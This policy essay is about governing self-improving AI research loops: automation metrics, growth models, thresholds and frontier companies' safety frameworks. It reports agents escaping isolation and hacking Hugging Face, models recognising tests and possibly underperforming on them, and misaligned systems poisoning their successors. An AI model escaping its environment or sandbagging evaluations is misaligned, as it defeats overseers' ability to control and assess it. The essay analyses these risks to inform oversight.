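# Designing governance for self-improving AI research loops before they are deployed

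## What is an automated research loop, and when does its deployment begin?

An automated research loop is a cycle in which AI systems propose, run and judge AI research, and the results are used to build or improve the systems that do the next round. No company has disclosed a loop that runs without people, but partial loops are already common. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

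In these partial loops, people still pick the questions, check the answers and decide what goes into the next model. A company can automate any one of those jobs while leaving the rest to people. Rules for a loop have to specify which jobs machines may take over and under what conditions, and that depends on what the work involves.

### One turn of the loop

AI research has a scientific side and an engineering side. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted, put hypotheses, experimental design and the division of computing power on the scientific side. Writing the code, collecting data, fixing bugs and watching an experiment for crashes fall to the engineers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a finer division into six phases: decide, design,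 build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI sorted its own agents' work by those phases in a report of September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.)

Suppose a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long mathematical proofs. The first step is to decide whether this is worth the computing time, and at present a person makes that decision. OpenAI reported that people set its research priorities and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

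A researcher then sketches an approach, such as a few thousand practice problems with an automatic checker, and asks an agent to build it. Researchers call such a set of automatically scored tasks a training environment. AI tools already do work here that no person would have had time for. One employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for training future models.

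The next step is a small training run, which an agent can launch, watch overnight and restart when it fails. Another model may grade the output, a common practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The agent writes up the result, and a researcher reads the write-up and decides whether the improvement is real. This review is important because agents can produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take substantial human correction, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes.

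If the improvement holds up, the company adds the new environment to the main training run of its next model. People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Once the new model is ready, researchers give it tasks that the old one failed, and the next turn of the loop starts with a more capable model.

The process becomes a loop when its results are used to build the next model. Chan and colleagues mention an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. The pipeline covered nearly every step above, but it would be part of a loop only if a person or system then used the paper's findings to train its successor.

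### Automation, self-improvement and explosion

AI research automation is the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do instead of people, whether or not the work gets faster. Toner and colleagues use a similar phrase more narrowly, for any use of AI that accelerates AI research. It is better to keep share and speed separate, because a company could automate half its work and still spend as long waiting for computing time.

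In its cumulative sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn, with each round adding to the capacity for the next. The term causes a lot of confusion because companies define it differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Raj's *AI is now building AI*, a Business Standard article of September 2026, reports that Anthropic uses a much stricter meaning, in which a model builds its successor fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement has probably begun under OpenAI's definition, but it has not begun under Anthropic's. The cumulative sense lies between the two, since it requires gains to carry over from round to round but allows people to remain involved.

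One possible consequence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The term goes back to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that one would follow the first machine smarter than a human. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better systems. They worry most about software, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately but must wait years for factories to produce better chips.

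A company could automate nearly all its research and achieve some self-improvement without an intelligence explosion, if each round yields less than the one before. Toner and colleagues found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off.

A research loop can improve itself without any program rewriting its own code, though people often picture self-improvement that way. In the proofs example, the agent that wrote the practice problems does not change, but its work changes a different model. The whole arrangement of models, staff, code and machines improves. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company could switch off any one of them and the loop would continue. A rule that covered only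 self-modifying programs would not apply to any of these agents.

One may object that this definition is too broad. Engineers have long used computer chips to design better chips, and some observers see AI in research as no more unusual than the move from paper to spreadsheets. Chan and colleagues accept the comparison with chips but say the difference is how much the AI systems contribute. As these systems replace people on more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one. This seems right, but it makes the definition a matter of degree, so applying it requires measuring how much the AI systems contribute.

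### How much of the work AI systems do

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 paper from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues introduce a taxonomy of activity that bears on recursive self-improvement. They place current systems well short of a closed loop because, although several frontier companies report that AI generates most of their new code, no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also complain that nobody systematically reports how much of the work is automated, or how far model improvements trace back to ideas from AI.

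Anthropic has used a scale from Epoch AI to rate automation from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), AI can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, a system would independently find a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

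Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher. Subtracting the 26% leaves more than 64% of the work, in which Claude collaborated under close direction. None of the measured work reached AL5. Raj and Mint both put the share Claude led at less than 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues put it at 1% in March. Both could be true if the share was just starting to climb, and the rise is about the same size either way.

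"Leads" suggests more autonomy than its definition requires, since a person still supplies the prompt and oversees the work. The definition is still much harder to meet than a measure based on the share of code AI writes. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, so a company can have AI write most of its code long before AI leads most of its research.

The 26% is best treated as a rough estimate. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also concedes that using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work is risky and that the industry has no standard method for such measurements. Without a standard method, a 26% reported by another company might mean something quite different.

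OpenAI measures success at tasks instead. Its November report estimates that in October agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely around these averages. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report, TechRadar, and the Russian outlet ixbt.com's article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they overlap.

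| Kind of work at OpenAI | Estimated success of agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Agents can monitor a training run well but are poor at starting one. They also fail at most attempts to build training environments for the next model, which is one of the steps they would have to do themselves for the research loop to be fully automated.

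OpenAI warned that part of the doubling from 23% to 46% may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers may have learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, which would exaggerate the progress, or they may have started delegating harder ones, which would hide some of it. In its earlier September report, OpenAI said it used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The figures therefore cover only delegated tasks that the classifier could judge, which is much less than all of AI research. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report involved at least one human intervention.

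Success rates are also weak evidence of where the ideas came from, so OpenAI asked its researchers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, staff who work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. These are the recollections of a few people at one company, but they concern the first step of the loop, over which people have kept the most control.

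OpenAI intends to give AI systems more control over research. It announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

In the newest outside check, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on November 5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people still control the process and AI mostly works as a research assistant, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating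 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one conclusion was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR had far better access than any journalist and was free to reach its own conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders have to take the finding largely on trust.

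### Deployment begins inside the company

Release to customers, the usual meaning of deployment, is too late a starting point for research loops. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. According to METR, the gains it observed at Anthropic came from internal models that the company had not released. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. If the law applied only from release, an examiner would first see such a model after it had helped to build the next one.

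The dangers also begin before release. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the development of later systems. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule about public release would not have covered these agents, because they were being used inside OpenAI.

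The relevant deployment is therefore internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Settling something "before deployment" means settling it before the company starts using a system for its own research, or before it expands that use.

The second half of that definition matters more, because a loop seldom has a clear start date. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, at the company's list prices. Between May and October, use per researcher grew elevenfold, from about half an eight-hour day of agent work per calendar day to 5.7. A rule that applied only at the start of a loop would not have been triggered in those five months.

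A company might widen its use of a research loop by giving its researchers a stronger model, running more agents at once, or letting agents launch training runs that they could previously only monitor. It might also stop asking a person to read the results, which would change the loop more than adding a thousand agents would but might not show up in any usage figure. Chan and colleagues want companies to report to governments and outside auditors how they decide whether to broaden the internal use of research systems. Companies can report this only if somebody makes the decision, and quite possibly nobody does when use grows because each researcher gradually runs more agents.

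## Why settle the rules before the loop runs?

Governments usually write rules for a technology after it has caused trouble, and writing them can take years. Chan and colleagues argue that this approach would fail for an automated research loop. If a loop compressed years of AI progress into months, a law that legislators began drafting when the acceleration started would take effect after most of it was over. They therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence about benefits and risks comes in.

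A government can write a rule long before applying it. It could set a limit on automated research, give an office the power to enforce it, and leave both unused for years. This can be worthwhile even without confidence that an intelligence explosion is coming. But the case for it does depend on an explosion being possible and threatening serious harm, and on rules written early being better than rules written in a hurry.

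### When a loop would speed itself up

Two effects compete in a fully automated loop. Better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, while each further improvement is harder to find than the one before. Chan and colleagues weigh them against each other with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding labour helps. At λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

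With a fixed human workforce, E stays the same. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises if β is positive. A company then has to keep hiring to maintain the same growth rate. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all followed this pattern.

Full automation changes the picture because the software is now the workforce. If a new version needs half the computing power to do the same work, the company can run twice as many automated researchers on the machines it already owns. E then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes

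(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. When r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and below 1 it fades.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the uncertainty is large enough that the 90% interval extends below 1 in two of the three subfields, and down to 0.38 in one of them.

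### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues work through an example using the average values for the three subfields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume that the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes 4.5 months, an estimate of today's pace. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The fifth doubling takes a month and a half, and the ninth takes about two weeks.

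For progress to become ten times as fast, A has to double about 8.5 times (the base-2 logarithm of 10, divided by 0.39). The paper rounds this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total. At that point a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This arithmetic soon stops making sense, because if doubling times kept shrinking at this rate, infinitely many more doublings would fit into the following two months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that economists have checked models of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year. The example is therefore a rough guide to the early part of an acceleration and can't be used to predict where it would end.

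The value of λ also looks high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.6, so each researcher would become more productive as their number grew. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, allow only values up to 1, reasoning that people working in parallel get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, which is still hardly enough time for a legislature that starts from nothing.

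In another respect the example is cautious, because it starts from today's pace and ignores the jump in labour that full automation would bring. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). At roughly 500,000 tokens for a day of one researcher's work, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate a range of 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

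The estimates of r may also be wrong. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which could bias the estimate either way. Computing power also grew rapidly over the period they studied, so some of the progress they credited to better ideas may have come from more computing power, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make r too low. So r > 1 is a plausible assumption, which is enough to justify preparing but not enough to forecast a date.

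### What could hold the loop back

The estimate of r already accounts for diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues discuss three other frictions that the worked example leaves out: shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time.

Computing power matters because ideas have to be tested. Extra labour can replace computing power if researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. But if every idea needs a test at nearly full scale, a million more researchers would mostly be waiting for the same machines.

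To find out which is closer to the truth, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily companies replace one input with another as relative prices change. When σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and a software explosion is possible. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. An explosion would then happen only if improvements became so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

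Whitfill and Wu have 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and two versions of the model gave them opposite answers. Over those years computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The first version, which uses these figures, gives a σ of 2.58, so computing power and researchers are strong substitutes. But frontier models also grew, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The second version allows for this and gives a σ of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without running more experiments achieves nothing.

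Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used one third as much for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%, though the categories may not match exactly. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it changed.

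Data could run short too. According to Chan and colleagues, internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have got around this by letting models learn from their own attempts, since a computer can check the answers. Many AI research tasks can be checked this way too, whereas biology often needs slow and expensive experiments. A loop might therefore become very good at improving algorithms without improving nearly as much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues model this case and find that a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms need not spread to the wider economy.

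Tasks that resist automation limit how fast research can go. If people still did a tenth of the work at their present speed, and nothing could proceed without it, research could never go more than ten times as fast as now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this human share as shrinking as technology advances, but leaves the rate open. If the share shrinks quickly, the limit keeps rising. Otherwise, human work continues to hold back the loop. Nobody has good data on that rate, but Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, and that success on benchmarks does not always make real work more productive.

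A partial speed-up could also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, even a perfect AI engineer can only double that efficiency. They expect growth spurts like this, in which AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to check and progress then stalls on the rest.

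Finally, a training run can take three months or more, no matter how many researchers are waiting for the result. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a limit from this delay. If each small gain in research ability produces a gain 1.5 times as large in the next generation, and a generation takes three months, the gain can grow at most about fivefold in a year. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

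### Has it started?

Probably not, on the best available calculation. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues treat this as a necessary condition for a software-driven explosion. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the same ratio as r;
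- the percentage by which research effort grows when AI capabilities grow by 1%;
- the percentage by which AI capabilities grow when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

The growth model above assumes full automation. In that case the last two factors multiply to 1, so the test reduces to r > 1. When people still do much of the work, a better model adds less to the research effort, so the product is smaller.

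Cunningham and colleagues then make what they describe as a back-of-the-envelope calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They find that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising lately. Engineers' impressions are a weak basis for judging whether such a precise threshold has been met.

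Measurements of overall progress don't settle the matter. In its November assessment, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Days before METR published, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Sceptics replied that METR's public report contained too little data and that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its capabilities, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The Institute for Progress, a US policy research organisation, reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking had found no recent speed-up as of August.

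Burtsev's model helps explain why this evidence is so hard to read. He describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. It rises when better AI adds more to research and when more of that gain survives testing and review to reach the next model, and it falls as research gets harder. When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one generation to the next, but if it is only just above 1, they grow so slowly that the change looks like ordinary progress. A company that buys more machines can advance very quickly even with a number well below 1.

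A government that waits for visible acceleration could therefore start some time after the loop has become self-amplifying. It could also mistake a spending boom for a self-amplifying loop and act too early. Human involvement does not reliably indicate safety either, because people who review AI-generated work efficiently can pass most of its gains on to the next model.

Measuring one company at a time could miss the point at which each gain starts to produce a larger one in the next generation. Burtsev shows that improvements passing between companies can push a whole industry past this point even when no single company has reached it. Suppose each of two companies retains 0.7 of every gain in its own next generation and passes 0.4 to the other. Each company's own 0.7 is below the threshold of 1, but every gain produces a total of 1.1 across the two companies.

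Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues could find no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems for research, and without such data nobody can properly estimate the strength of the feedback. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report these figures in a standard form. This is the clearest case for an early rule, since governments can't activate anything "as evidence emerges" if the companies keep the evidence to themselves.

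### What could go wrong without preparation

An explosion would leave society less time to adapt. Chan and colleagues expect this to do the most harm where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, deliver it and give it to each person. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so defence might keep pace with attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought a marked jump in cyber capabilities, and in the most worrying scenarios described by the Institute for Progress, jumps of that size would come every week or every day.

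Physical work would slow some of this down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research as needing both thinking and physical resources, and gives thinking a weight of about 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending. On that assumption, a hundredfold increase in thinking with the same laboratories and equipment multiplies research effort about 25 times. That is a quarter of the gain in a field that needs only thinking, but society would still struggle to keep up.

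Loss of oversight is a different kind of harm. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice a problem and may lose the expertise to fix it. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of its successors. It might also escape the environment it was supposed to work in, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they hacked Hugging Face.

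This harm doesn't depend on r. A company could automate all its research, progress no faster than today, and still end up with nobody who understood how its newest model worked. So, unlike the argument about speed, the argument for settling who stays in control holds even if every friction is as strong as the sceptics think and research doesn't accelerate.

The third danger is that an explosion could weaken the checks on power. Chan and colleagues point out that rival states, companies and branches of government restrain one another only while none can vastly out-think the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that prospect could tempt its rivals to strike first. Within a country, a company whose internal models were far ahead of publicly available ones might gain a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. In the longer run, officials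 who automated the main functions of the state would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. The Institute for Progress calls this danger speculative, which is fair, since there is no equivalent of the Hugging Face incident to cite.

Some developments would reduce these risks. AI might surpass humans in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so in most other areas, which would give people some warning. It could also speed up safety research, and rivals could catch up quickly enough to keep any one actor from dominating. Chan and colleagues accept these possibilities and still think the remaining risk deserves urgent attention. Their view seems reasonable for harms that would be hard to reverse, although they give no probability for any of those harms.

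### The case for waiting

Ball takes the prospect of rapid self-improvement seriously, but he still opposed early standards when he wrote about it in February. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he predicted that automated research would arrive gradually and almost entirely out of public view. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* describes a range of outcomes, and he considered both ends plausible. At the low end, companies would produce noticeably better models every one to two months. At the high end, they would reach something like superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years.

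Ball objected that policymakers wouldn't know what to write. At the time there were no safety or security standards for frontier models, no cybersecurity rules for the companies that build them, and no special testing requirements for AI systems engineered by other AI systems. Ball doubted that officials could design any of these well, and thought an attempt would probably make existing practice worse. He also expected advanced AI to change what standards could achieve and what people would want from them, so a rule written then might soon be obsolete.

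This is a serious problem for rules that set technical details in advance. A rule that specified today's best method for monitoring agents could force companies to keep using it after a better one appeared. It is less of a problem for rules about who must be told what. Ball himself favoured outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. He compared the existing arrangement to a law that makes companies publish their accounts without requiring anyone to check them.

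By November, Ball went further. In *Iron Makes Iron*, writing in a personal capacity, he called it a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight, and supported laws, regulations and norms to prevent it worldwide. He described this as a relatively narrow risk and worried that a wider fear of self-improvement would lead governments to restrict ordinary uses of AI in research. However, somebody would still need to define "practical" control for his narrow rule. A person who approves 500 changes a day without reading them has only nominal control, and ruling that out requires the kind of detailed drafting that Ball thought officials would do badly.

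Delay can also do harm. The Institute for Progress lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the benefits that slower AI development could postpone. People who would have received a treatment two years earlier are worse off whether or not the feared intelligence explosion ever happens. Fist and Khan, writing for the institute in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, reply that good preparation might allow capabilities to improve faster than they do today and reach more people, because companies could put computing power and staff into applications and safety research instead of the riskiest internal work. They may be right, but chips used to serve customers can't train better models at the same time, so some future benefits would still come later.

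Whoever holds the power to slow research could abuse it. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to have such powers, give the example of a badly designed mechanism that let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. A dormant power carries this risk too, since a later government may activate it for reasons its drafters never intended. Legislators can reduce the risk by specifying what evidence is required before anyone may use the power, which is easier to do in advance than during an emergency.

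An imperfect rule written early may be better than one written in a few weeks in response to serious risks. The Institute for Progress expects the public and political leaders to demand action if such risks appear, and fears that they would then adopt crude measures. It cites a recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also prevent people from using the same computing power to solve other problems.

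### Measures worth having either way

The Institute for Progress tries to get around the uncertainty by proposing measures that governments would be unlikely to regret. In Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the authors admit they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They ask that any measure meet five criteria:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
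2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It does not create a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

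More money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, is fairly easy to justify. The institute wants CAISI to have a budget of at least $84 million a year, which is small compared with what AI companies spend, and the extra expertise would help with other AI risks even if self-improvement stalled. The institute also wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, but it prefers that they publish figures about the science of AI voluntarily. That may not be enough, because these are largely the figures needed to estimate how strong the feedback is.

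The third criterion narrows the list most. It excludes an immediate cap on automated research, because a cap would be expensive if the danger proved small. But expensive precautions can be worthwhile when the possible loss is large enough, and someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would not want to rule them out from the start. The institute responds by making the expensive part conditional. Experts would specify in advance which activities are likely to pose severe risks, and companies would face incentives to move resources elsewhere only once those activities crossed a threshold.

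A conditional plan also partly addresses Ball's objection. The institute wants CAISI to draft guidelines for very rapid capability growth, with advice from companies and outside evaluators, and says that nobody would need to follow them exactly. The guidelines would be useful mainly because they would make officials and companies plan together for what to do once such growth begins. Officials could revise such a plan every few months, so they would not have to get it right the first time.

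Some of the 23 recommendations are hard to call low-regret, such as tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which are intended to gain time by extending the American lead. Someone who expects those controls to push China to race harder would regret them a good deal, whatever happened with automated research.

At RAND, Sarma and colleagues apply a related test and look for policy options that perform well across a range of plausible development trajectories. A cheap measure can still fail this test if it would be useless on some of those trajectories. A fixed limit on the number of automated researchers would do badly, because it would be pointless if r were below 1 and might be far too loose if r were 1.9. Securing research agents against tampering would do much better, because the agents have insider access and would need protection even if progress levels off next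 year.

It would also help to start regular reporting of how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments before the loop runs. The figures could give an early warning if progress accelerated, and would help calm fears of a capabilities explosion if it levelled off. Rules about when to slow a loop need more groundwork. According to the Institute for Progress, the US government and the frontier companies have not yet agreed on any risk guidelines for a capabilities explosion driven by automated research.

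## At what point should special rules begin?

A plan that takes effect only once automated research becomes dangerous needs a threshold, fixed in advance, at which further safeguards or decisions are required. Companies and governments could base this threshold on what a model can do, how much research AI systems carry out, how fast AI is progressing, or how far human oversight has fallen behind. Some of these measures can give a company months of warning before it loses control of a research loop, while others can only confirm that it already has.

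### Early warnings and late confirmations

Most existing thresholds concern capability. A company tests a new model on research tasks and adds safeguards if the model does well enough. Such tests can warn early because the company can run them before giving the model important work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, describes five tests that OpenAI used for the two models it released in November. In one, the model must work out why OpenAI experiments failed by reading their code and logs. In another, it must write a kernel that runs faster than a reference version. The other three involve training a small language model in less time, improving an existing model on a fixed budget, and solving machine-learning competition problems.

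Testing gives no warning if the company misjudges the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that broke out in July, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Models can also recognise tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. A model that performs worse when it recognises a test could score below a threshold that its real ability exceeds.

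A company could instead track how much time its AI systems spend on research. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. A threshold set at equal hours would have been crossed during the summer. A company can see this in its usage logs within days, long before the agents' work reaches a finished model. But the logs don't measure the value of the work, and a night an agent spends on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as a night that leads to a discovery.

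The speed of progress is the measure closest to what people fear about an intelligence explosion, but it usually allows the danger to be confirmed only late. In the growth model of Chan, Winter and colleagues, using their average values, progress reaches twice its starting pace after about nine and a half months and ten times that pace after 17. If a company waited six months to make sure the twofold acceleration would last, it would have less than two months left before the tenfold acceleration.

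Oversight can fall behind even when research is not speeding up. A company can get an early warning by tracking how much time reviewers spend on each change, because a decline can show up before anything has gone wrong. Counting the errors that reviewers missed gives a later warning, because some of those errors may already have shaped the next model.

### Thresholds at three companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written thresholds for AI research into their safety policies. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but its November assessments still used the same two levels. Anthropic's threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's two are in its Frontier Safety Framework, cited here in the September 2025 version.

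| Threshold | Condition | Safeguard | Company's own finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Security controls, with risks sufficiently reduced before deployment | GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol did not |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model can fully automate AI research | Safeguards during development as well, whatever the plans for release | GPT-6.2 Astra rated below it |
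| Anthropic | AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate for a sustained period, and the acceleration is attributable to AI | In the May 2025 version, security against theft by states and a written case on misalignment risks | Anthropic told prospective investors in late 2026 that it might soon meet it |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use | Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it in November 2025 |
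| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stricter security still, and a safety case before large-scale internal use | Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it in November 2025 |

In July, OpenAI found that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached its High level for AI self-improvement. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra at High and called it the first such model it had released outside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports the rating. Infobae reports that in an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The survey question closely matches the condition for High, so the result supports the rating, although a preference is weaker evidence than a measured gain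 in output.

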